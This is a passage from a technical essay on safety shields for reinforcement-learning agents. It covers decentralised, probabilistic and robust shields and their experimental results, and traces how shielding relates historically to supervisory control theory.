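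In an example from Melcer and colleagues, two agents must choose the same action in state $s_0$ and opposite actions in state $s_1$, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the algorithm fixes agent 1's action first, agent 2 has no action that is right in both states. If it fixes agent 2's action first, agent 1 can still choose the right action in each state. Melcer and colleagues therefore write the choices for all states as one logical formula and use a SAT solver to search for a combination of choices that makes the formula true.

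They tested this on agents that have to move at every step and see only adjacent squares, unless one of them turns on a flashlight that then has to recharge. Earlier methods couldn't produce local shields for this task. The new shields prevented all collisions, but at a price in average return:

| Grid and recharge time | Local shields | Local shields with one step of history | Central shield | No shield |
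|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 6×6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 |
| 10×10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 |

The central shield is included only for comparison, since these agents can't communicate. Remembering one earlier step helped a great deal, because agents that have just seen each other can move safely for a short time after the light goes out. Results on the larger grid varied a lot between runs, so the local shields' lead over the central one there may not mean much.

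*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives local shields a longer memory. In its most extreme example, two agents observe nothing, so a shield that uses only the current observation can't tell one step from the next. But the designer can specify a sequence of safe states that takes both agents to their targets, and each local shield can follow it by counting steps. Each shield can rely on the other agent's position because the other shield enforces the same plan, just as the press could start safely because the supervisor had locked the guard.

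Their shields may run out of safe actions to offer. In tests with two agents choosing random allowed actions on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles, the more permissive of two shields always prevented collisions. When the agents could see one square in each direction, both reached their targets in 90.6% of runs and the shield never failed. When they could see nothing, both reached their targets in 29.5% of runs and the shield failed in 32.5%. A shield in the original sense must always offer an action, so this method gives up that part of the guarantee when the agents see too little.

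### Letting the team choose between shields

If there is no most permissive set of local shields, someone has to decide which agent gives way. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) addresses this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield may assume that other agents meet certain guarantees. Adalat and colleagues describe the method as putting the agents in a fixed order, where each may rely only on the guarantees of agents before it.

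Adalat and colleagues allow the promises to depend on each other circularly. In the two-agent example, agent 2 might promise always to choose 0, which lets agent 1 choose freely. A computation like the one for a safety game checks all the promises together and turns them into a list of actions for each agent. The designer prepares a library of such contracts, and a learning algorithm selects the one that gives the team the most reward. If (1, 0) gives the most reward, the algorithm can learn to select the contract in which agent 2 always chooses 0.

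This adds a way to choose between incomparable shields by reward without risking a violation while the team learns. The older limit remains, since each contract still excludes some safe behaviour. Adalat and colleagues prove that the team can recover the best safe deterministic policy if the library contains a contract that permits it.

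## What if the model is probabilistic or wrong?

A shield can limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out. But in general, no shield can both guarantee such a limit and permit every policy that respects it. A shield or supervisor protects only against what its model includes. Newer shields allow for errors in the model's probabilities, but they can't detect when the designer has labelled a dangerous state as safe.

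### When no action is completely safe

Suppose a drone's motors rarely cut out. If the model lets the environment stop the motors at any time, the drone can crash no matter what the agent does. The initial state is then outside the winning region, and no worst-case shield exists. Removing motor failures from the model would make a shield possible, but the model would then leave out a real danger.

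*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a compromise that assigns such failures a probability and limits the risk. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps is at most ε, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible after that action.

Let $x_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from *s* within *k* steps. It is 1 if *s* is unsafe, and 0 if *s* is safe and *k* = 0. Otherwise,

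$$x_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{k-1}(s')$$

where *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. For *k* = *h*, the sum is the risk of action *a*, and the shield allows *a* if this risk is at most ε. The computation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon *h*.

In cell 4A, for example, the delivery drone's safest move is north, but the wind may push it into a building. Suppose this happens with probability 0.05 and the drone is out of danger once it reaches 4B. The lowest risk in 4A is then 0.05. Flying east from 3A takes the drone to 4A with probability 0.95 and otherwise to 4B, so the risk of that move is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A worst-case shield forbids the move. A probabilistic shield with ε = 0.05 allows it, but one with ε = 0.03 does not.

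The horizon is necessary because a small risk that recurs forever will eventually cause a violation with probability 1. A designer might set *h* to the mission length or the battery life. The designer must also choose a fallback, such as landing, for states where every action exceeds the threshold.

### Taking the allowed risk at every step

An agent with such a shield can exceed the bound by repeatedly taking the allowed risk. In an example from the survey, the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1. The agent can choose action A or B, and it meets the requirement if it chooses B at most once. Suppose A is harmless and B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The shield allows B at every step, because the agent could choose A at every later step. An agent that chooses B four times reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

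The shield calculates the risk afresh at each step, so for an agent that has survived the first B, another B again carries a risk of 0.1. But out of 1,000 agents that took the first B, about 100 have already failed, and the requirement allows no more failures.

A permissive scheduler takes past risks into account when deciding which actions to allow, so that the bound holds whichever of them the agent chooses. In the example, it allows B only if the agent hasn't chosen it before. The survey still prefers the simpler shield, because permissive schedulers are hard to compute and tend to be conservative. They forbid actions because of earlier risks even if nothing went wrong. Never allowing B would also work here, but rules that strict can leave an agent with no actions even when safe policies exist. If the bound is meant to hold for whole missions, though, the designer has to count past risks.

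### Why there is no most permissive probabilistic shield

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield both guarantees the bound and permits every policy that respects it. The paper's example has five states and a bound of 0.5. The agent's first action takes it to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. In each of these states, it can choose a harmless action or one that always ends in disaster.

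A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the states $s_1$ and $s_2$ satisfies the bound. To permit both such policies, the shield has to allow the action in both states, because in $s_1$ it has no information about what the agent would have done in $s_2$. But then it also permits a policy that takes the action in both states and fails with probability 1.

This resembles the factory press with an unobservable guard, where two supervisors were each safe but their combined permissions were not. Here the shield observes everything that happens, but a bound on probability also depends on what would have happened in the other branch. The union argument from supervisory control therefore fails, and there can be several best shields. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it guarantees the bound and permitting any further policy would break that guarantee. For a bound of 0,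 there is again a single most permissive shield.

The paper also defines two shields that are easy to compute. In its example, an agent passes three points. At each of the first two, it can take or avoid a 10% risk, and at the third a 10% risk is unavoidable. The total risk is therefore between 10% and 27.1%, and the shield must keep it within a bound of 20%. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first risk, its total risk is 14.5% if it then avoids the second risk and about 23% if it takes it.

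- The optimistic shield assumes that the agent will be careful, so it accepts the coin toss. It never blocks a policy that respects the bound, but it may let through one that doesn't.
- The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent will be reckless, so it overrules the coin toss. It always guarantees the bound, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a worst-case shield.

Heck and colleagues build a more permissive safe shield by starting with only the safest actions and going through a record of the agent's choices. They also permit each recorded choice if doing so keeps the worst-case risk within the bound. The result depends on the order of the record, and a permissive shield may need a lot of data.

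The shield may learn from new choices only between episodes. If it updated during an episode, it could permit disaster in whichever of $s_1$ and $s_2$ the agent had reached. The agent would then fail every time, even though each update would look safe.

### Ghosts and wind

An early probabilistic shield compared each action with the safest one available. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow an action *a* if

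$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(a')$$

With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always allows at least one action, but it doesn't limit the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make a violation likely.

Jansen and colleagues' main achievement was to handle much larger models. They tested the shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. A full model of the classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, largely because it records which dots remain. The dots don't affect safety, and removing them leaves about 10¹² states. They also computed the shield separately for each state, looked only ten steps ahead, and ignored ghosts too far away to matter. For the largest maze, computing the shield took about six hours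 on one processor core.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for the 300 training games. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still helped the player survive longer, and in the largest maze it raised the average score from −129 to 340.

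*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates a fixed threshold ε with the delivery drone. The wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, and the shield looks 20 steps ahead. Lower values of ε led to fewer violations during training.

| Shield | Path that the agent learned |
|---|---|
| none | the shortest and narrowest, with a fairly high risk of a crash |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls |
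| ε = 0 | the longest, all the way around the building |

Agents allowed to take a small risk learned faster and earned more reward than agents with no shield or with ε = 0. However, crashes also reduced these agents' reward, so they had a reason to avoid using up the allowed risk at every step. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about agents that gain from taking risks.

### Supervisors for random plants

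Control theorists have also added probabilities to their models. Oura, Ushio and Sakakibara (2021) summarise this work in *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*. In the first version, the specification is probabilistic too, and the theory gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a supervisor to achieve it. Later versions allow a range of probabilities, look for the closest achievable approximation, or deal with partial observation. These specifications describe how likely the plant's strings of events should be, whereas a probabilistic shield only limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

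Oura and colleagues themselves use specifications in temporal logic, as shielding does. In their model, the supervisor allows a set of events ξ in state *s*, and the probability of the next state *s*′ is

$$P(s' \mid s, \xi) = \sum_{e \in \xi} P_E(e \mid s, \xi)\, P_T(s' \mid s, e)$$

where $P_E$ is the probability that event *e* occurs and $P_T$ is the probability that it leads to *s*′. Since $P_E$ depends on ξ, forbidding one event can make the others more likely, including uncontrollable ones. In one state of their example, an uncontrollable error can occur. A violation is practically certain if the supervisor forbids both controllable events, but has a probability of only about 0.5 if it allows one of them. In the basic theory, by contrast, forbidding every controllable event is always the safest choice.

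The method first turns the specification into a safety condition. For a requirement such as "visit the goal again and again", this in effect limits how many steps the plant may spend away from the goal. The method then assigns negative rewards to violations and computes a value for allowing each controllable event on its own. A value of exactly 0 means the plant can avoid a violation with certainty.

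In states where the supervisor can exclude violations completely, it allows every controllable event with a value of 0. Elsewhere it allows only the best event, because allowing a second would change the probabilities. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' result that a most permissive shield is guaranteed only for a bound of 0.

If the probabilities are unknown, Oura and colleagues use reinforcement learning in two stages. The program first identifies the states from which the supervisor can exclude violations, and then learns how to reach them with the highest probability.

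### When the environment leaves the model

All these guarantees depend on the model being right. In the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system wins automatically once the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Suppose the level rises by at most 2 litres a second in the abstraction of the water tank, but a faulty valve lets in 3. Every action then counts as winning, so the shield permits everything from that point on, even opening the valve when the tank is almost full.

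The construction doesn't include a warning, although the shield's state shows that the abstraction was wrong. An engineer could use that state to trigger an alarm or a fallback, but this would not help if the first unexpected event is itself the accident, such as a jump in the level from 98 to 101 litres.

A supervisor also depends on its model, but its default can be the opposite. If an unexpected event takes the string outside a prefix-closed specification *K*, no continuation of that string is in *K*, so the supervisor from the controllability theorem forbids every controllable event. Doing so is safer for a factory machine that can stand still than for a car that needs to brake.

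### One supervisor for several possible plants

An engineer may know that the real plant is one of several, $G_1, \dots, G_n$, but not which one. Robust supervisory control looks for one supervisor that works for all of them. For a safety specification, the basic theory is enough. A prefix-closed *K* is controllable for every plant in the family exactly when

$$KE_{uc} \cap \big(L(G_1) \cup \dots \cup L(G_n)\big) \subseteq K$$

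The engineer can therefore combine the plants into one that can do whatever any of them can do, and compute the largest controllable part of the specification for that combined plant.

The drawback is that the supervisor must guard against the worst plant in the family. In the production line with a one-place buffer, suppose machine 1 might be a model that sometimes delivers two parts per start. The supervisor must then never let it start, even if the real machine delivers only one. But if the machine first generated an event that revealed its model, the supervisor could let the one-part model start, since only one plant could have generated that string.

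Nonblocking has to hold for each plant separately, because the combined plant can appear nonblocking after a string from which only $G_1$ can still finish its task. If the real plant is $G_2$, it may be stuck.

A worst-case shield is robust in this sense because its abstraction covers a whole family of MDPs. But the abstraction describes only what can happen, not how likely it is, so a probabilistic shield must also allow for errors in its probabilities.

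### Allowing for errors in the probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability distribution in the MDP with a set of possible distributions. The shield has to keep the probability of a violation to at most *p*, even if an opponent picks the worst distribution from the set at every step.

They obtain the sets by trying every action many times in a simulator and computing a confidence interval for the probability of each outcome. If an action has never led to a crash in *N* trials, the upper end of the interval is

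$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N}$$

where τ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. With τ = 0.05, the crash probability could still be 3.6% after 100 trials and 0.37% after 1,000. All the intervals have to be right at the same time, so a large model needs a much smaller τ and therefore more trials.

The shield also keeps a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. It starts at *p*. When the agent chooses an action *a* in state *s*, it also assigns a budget *v*(*s*′) to every possible next state *s*′. If *y* is the current budget, the shield allows the choice only if

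$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s') \le y$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible distributions. Each next state must get at least as much budget as the agent needs there if it behaves as safely as possible, and an unsafe state needs a budget of 1.

This prevents the agent from taking the same risk repeatedly. In the example with actions A and B, the budget starts at 0.1. Choosing B uses 0.1 × 1 for the bad outcome, which leaves nothing for the good one, so the agent must choose A from then on. If the budget started at 0.2 instead, the agent would have 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 left after surviving the first B and could choose B once more.

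Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits stays within the limit for all distributions in the sets. If the true probabilities lie in the sets, the guarantee holds in the real environment. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the restriction loses almost no reward compared with the best safe policy, and that this loss shrinks as the sets become smaller.

This does not contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because their shields use only the agent's past and present choices, whereas here the agent must also divide its risk budget in advance. In the example with $s_1$ and $s_2$, it can reserve the whole budget for one state or the other, but not for both.

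The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, with 10 to 20,000 trials per action in each state. A shield computed as if the estimated probabilities were exact often missed the required safety level with few or moderately many trials, although its agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the required level wherever they could be computed. With few trials, they were more restrictive and their agents earned less, and in one version of *Pac-Man* the sets were at first too large for any shield to exist. With more trials, the rewards approached those obtained with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

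Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the evidence for the guarantee comes mainly from the proof. The proof assumes that the designer knows which outcomes can occur or how rare the rarest one is, because no number of trials can show that an outcome is impossible. A guarantee based on trials in a simulator covers the real environment only if the simulator behaves like it.

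Two other papers from 2026 also combine probabilistic shields with data: *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which is for agents that learn from existing records, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### What the data cannot correct

None of these methods checks whether the specification is right or whether the designer has labelled the states correctly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn the probabilities but take the labels as given. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

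Suppose a construction crane now stands in a cell that the drone's map marks as free. Trials in a simulator built from that map can show how often the wind blows the drone into the cell, but not that it would crash there. More trials would make the shield more permissive, but no better at keeping the drone away from the crane.

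## Did the authors of shielding know of supervisory control?

At least one of them, Rüdiger Ehlers, did. He co-wrote the 2017 paper in which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for learning agents, and he was first author on the papers, starting in 2014, that reduced supervisory control to reactive synthesis. But the 2017 paper doesn't mention supervisory control. Its method comes from reactive synthesis and from research on correcting systems while they run. Control theorists combined supervisors with reinforcement learning before shields existed, and some of their later papers don't mention shields.

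### The citation record

The table shows whether the two founding papers on shields and two papers from 2025 cite supervisory control theory, state how their own subject corresponds to it, or use one of its theorems. Each paper was checked against its own reference list.

| Paper | Entries in the list | Works by Ramadge and Wonham | States a correspondence | Uses a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
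| Bloem and colleagues (2015) | 20 | none | no | no |
| Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) | 24 | none | no | no |
| *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) | 40 | the 1987 paper | yes | no |
| Anand and colleagues (2025) | 60 | the 1989 survey | only a common ancestry | no |

Both founding papers cite other work by Ehlers. Bloem and colleagues cite a 2014 paper on systems that tolerate occasional faults, and Alshiekh and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on reinforcement learning under temporal-logic constraints.

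*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* contains the clearest acknowledgement of supervisory control. It cites the 1987 paper once in a list of techniques for computing shields, and again for the statement that shielding "can be interpreted in the general framework of supervisory control theory". The survey doesn't give conditions for this interpretation or cite the reduction by Ehlers and colleagues, which shows how to turn a problem from one field into a problem from the other.

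Anand and colleagues trace the concept of shielding to the monitoring of running programs, citing papers from 1999 and 2002, and to the formal supervision of control software, citing Ramadge and Wonham. They don't explain how a shield relates to a supervisor, and their own method builds on strategy templates, which come from research on games.

The third test is the hardest to pass, and Melcer, Amato and Tripakis came closest in 2024. They used the undecidability results for decentralised control to judge what their shields for agents that observe different things could achieve, although those results don't strictly settle their easier problem. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) cites both fields.

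### What a missing citation can show

The reference lists are poor evidence of what anyone knew. Ehlers had published the reduction three years before the 2017 paper on shields, so he knew that supervisory control problems can be solved as games. A reader who saw only the 2017 paper's reference list would have guessed that he didn't know this.

Two other researchers have also published on both sides:

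- Stavros Tripakis proved undecidability results about decentralised observation and control in 2004. He later worked with Melcer and Amato on shields for several agents.
- Anne-Kathrin Schmuck was the first author of the comparison between reactive synthesis and supervisory control for processes that never stop. She is also a co-author of Anand and colleagues' paper, which doesn't cite that comparison although it too deals with goals that a system must reach again and again.

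Papers also leave out works from their own field. The 40 references in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* don't include the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. The survey instead credits the first shields for reinforcement learning to the 2017 journal article "Shield synthesis" by Könighofer and colleagues. The survey's acknowledgements thank Ehlers for "his great contributions to shields for reinforcement learning", so the omission can hardly be due to ignorance.

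Authors may leave out a work because they lack space, think their readers won't know it, or don't consider it relevant. The reference lists in the founding papers therefore don't show whether the other authors knew of supervisory control. Readers would not have learned from these papers that it existed.

### Where the first shields came from

Bloem and colleagues relate their work to reactive synthesis, which returned to the logician Alonzo Church's problem of constructing a correct system from a logical specification. They cite Church's paper for the 1962 International Congress of Mathematicians and a 1969 paper in which Büchi and Landweber solved conditions of this kind with finite-state strategies. Both papers predate the first version of Ramadge and Wonham's theory, from 1982, so the idea of computing a strategy from a specification did not have to come from control engineering.

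Reactive synthesis normally produces a whole system and needs a complete specification of it. Bloem and colleagues instead wanted to keep an existing design and protect a few critical properties. The closest precedents were in runtime enforcement, where a monitor intervenes in a running program. They discuss three methods:

- Schneider (2000) halts the program if it violates the policy.
- Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2009) use "edit automata", which can suppress actions or insert new ones.
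- Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2012) hold actions back and release them once the run has turned out to be safe.

None of these works for the traffic-light controller, because the shield has to correct its outputs at once, without adding or dropping a time step. A supervisor would not have been a ready-made solution either, because it acts before an event occurs and may forbid every controllable event. Here the controller has already produced its output, and the shield has to replace it.

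The algorithm for the first shields builds on earlier work on robust synthesis by some of the same researchers. The goal of that work was a complete design that satisfies as much of its specification as possible when its assumptions fail. After a fault, the earlier method used heuristics and the user's input to choose the state from which to continue monitoring, whereas the shield tracks every state that could be the right one. Bloem and colleagues also compare their limit of *k* correction steps with "k-resilience", from Ehlers and Topcu's 2014 paper. K-resilience is about tolerating bursts of up to *k* faults, while the shield's limit is on how long recovery may take.

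Alshiekh and colleagues took the idea of a shield from this paper and adapted it to learning agents. They describe safety research in reinforcement learning and in formal methods as "mostly isolated" from each other. The closest idea they find in reinforcement learning is a human teacher who gives the learner advice to prevent a catastrophe. They suggest thinking of the shield as a teacher who provides safe actions only when absolutely necessary.

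Among work in formal methods, Alshiekh and colleagues discuss the 2015 paper by Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, whose approach looks a lot like supervisory control. It first computes a strategy that allows several correct actions, and reinforcement learning then narrows these down to reduce initially unknown costs. Alshiekh and colleagues object that this technique doesn't work with function approximation, which includes neural networks, and therefore can't be used in complex settings. They also point out that the effort needed to compute a shield doesn't depend on the parts of the system irrelevant to safety.

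### Supervisors for learning agents

Control engineers had a similar arrangement five years before the first shield. In Neto's doctoral thesis from Lisbon, *Planning, Learning and Control Under Uncertainty* (2010), a supervisor determines offline what a robot is allowed to do, and reinforcement learning optimises the robot's policy within those bounds.

Neto's model runs in continuous time, and its events occur at random moments. Controllable events, such as starting or stopping an action, occur immediately after the agent decides on them, so the environment can't act in between. The turns in a shield's safety game have the same effect.

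In the practical example, a robot moves around a map and interacts with a person. One supervisor keeps the robot from heading towards walls and another regulates the interaction. Neto compared the total reward under different supervisory schemes, both with full observation and with some events hidden. The thesis also derives conditions under which the learning algorithm converges, a question Alshiekh and colleagues later had to answer for shields.

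Twelve years after Neto's thesis, Raman and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, their paper was the first to bridge supervisory control and reinforcement learning. Their nine references include three works on supervisory control, but none on shields, and they don't include Neto's thesis. Unlike the four papers in the table, theirs uses a theorem directly, applying the controllability condition before training to decide whether any policy can satisfy the rules.

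They explain why a learning problem would need this theory. An MDP normally includes uncontrollable events only in its transition probabilities, which works well if the goal is to optimise an expected reward or cost. But if a safety rule refers to an uncontrollable event, such as an accidental drop or a breakdown, the model must represent that event explicitly. Alshiekh and colleagues had met the same need with an abstraction that lists the environment's possible responses without their probabilities.

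Chen's 56 references include Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper and a textbook on supervisory control, as well as several papers on shields, including the one by Alshiekh and colleagues. Chen counts shielding among the approaches closest to the paper's own method, because they also run an automaton for the specification alongside a model of the agent. According to Chen, shielding has a different goal. It looks for the best policy under a restriction, whereas Chen wants the agent to obey the restriction while learning the values of the unrestricted problem. Chen leaves uncontrollable actions to future work and calls this extension an important step towards a formal connection between supervisory control and reinforcement learning.

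Recent work can still connect the two subjects only loosely. In a short paper, *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems*, Dony and Yang (2025) train a program on a system with three ordinary states and a fourth that it should avoid. In state 2, the event *a* leads to the fourth state, and the event *b* is uncontrollable. The program has to choose between allowing only *b* and allowing both events, which is the kind of decision a supervisor makes.

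The program receives a penalty of 1,000 whenever it enters the fourth state. After 10,000 episodes, it values allowing both events at −628 and allowing only *b* at 0, so it has found the right rule. But it needed the penalty to learn this, while supervisory control theory gives the same rule without any trials because the model shows where *a* leads. In a second version with rewards for some of the other transitions, the program values allowing both events at 18.5 and allowing only *b* at 68.5, so it only ranks the dangerous option lower, whereas a supervisor would remove it.

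None of Dony and Yang's ten references is about shields, and none is by Ramadge or Wonham, although the paper is about supervisors and uncontrollable events. *Nonblocking Modular Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2025, combines the two subjects in the opposite direction, using learning to compute a supervisor.

### Reinvention or separate descent?

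One could argue that computer scientists reinvented control engineers' supervisory control under a new name, shielding. Under the right conditions, a pre-shield permits the same actions as a supervisor. Ramadge and Wonham published their theory three decades before shielding, and Neto applied it to a learning agent seven years before Alshiekh and colleagues applied shielding to one.

Alternatively, shields may have developed from reactive synthesis and runtime enforcement, and reached the same idea independently of supervisory control. The founding papers support this explanation because they borrow specific things from that work, including safety games, logical notation and earlier research on robust synthesis. Reactive synthesis and supervisory control were separate long before shields, which could have inherited that separation.

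The order in which the two kinds of shield appeared also suggests that shielding developed independently of supervisory control. The 2015 shield replaced wrong outputs, which no supervisor in the original theory can do. The pre-shield, the form closest to a supervisor, came two years later, when Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that can choose from a list of actions. If shielding had come from supervisory control, the first shield would probably have forbidden actions instead of replacing them.

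The two fields also had different reasons for restricting a system as little as possible. Bloem and colleagues wanted to preserve useful properties of a design that nobody had written down, while Ramadge and Wonham wanted a unique best solution.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits Fulton and Platzer with independently introducing a related concept, justified speculative control, which uses a theorem prover to check actions in continuous systems. If theorem proving and safety games led independently to much the same device, the resemblance between shields and supervisors is weak evidence that shielding was borrowed from supervisory control.

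Shielding therefore seems more likely to have developed separately from supervisory control. The pre-shield still wasn't new, since Neto's robot had already learned within limits set by a supervisor. Ehlers knew both fields and could have brought some influence from supervisory control, but the published record contains no evidence of this. Anand and colleagues remarked that shielding traces back to supervisory control, but they did so ten years after the first shield.

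### What the separation cost

The demonstrable harm is mostly duplicated work. Alshiekh and colleagues proved minimum interference for pre-shields, a result that already followed from supervisory control. Research on permissive strategies in games was another earlier source, and Anand and colleagues cite a 2002 paper on the subject by Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz.

Control theorists also repeated work on shielding. The supervisor in Raman and colleagues' algorithm is in effect a pre-shield whose state the agent can observe, which Alshiekh and colleagues had described five years earlier. Raman and colleagues present being able to check before training whether the rules are enforceable as an advantage of supervisory control. Solving a shield's safety game provides the same check.

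Chen proves that a supervisor exists if it can forbid every action. The controllability theorem already covers this case, since its condition always holds when every event is controllable. Chen acknowledges that the result is a special case of the older theory.

Chen's description of shielding is less accurate. Chen groups shielding with methods that prune actions "statically", meaning that an action forbidden in a state is forbidden on every visit to that state. Chen also says the main novelty of the new approach is that its decisions depend on the agent's earlier actions. But the water tank shield already makes such decisions, because it considers when the agent last switched the valve before allowing another switch.

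Control researchers also missed some of each other's work. Raman and colleagues claim to be first, but they overlook Neto's thesis. A year later, Chen's paper leaves uncontrollable actions in reinforcement learning to future work and doesn't cite Raman and colleagues, who had already applied the controllability theorem to that case. Better contact between researchers in shielding and supervisory control would not have prevented either omission.

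A more serious consequence would be claiming that a shield guarantees something a theorem had ruled out. The risk is greatest in environments where some events are hidden or several agents observe different things, because intuitions from the fully observed case fail there. The work on the main shields for such environments avoids this mistake. Carr and colleagues avoid it because their shield observes every action the agent takes, and Melcer, Amato and Tripakis took the undecidability results into account.
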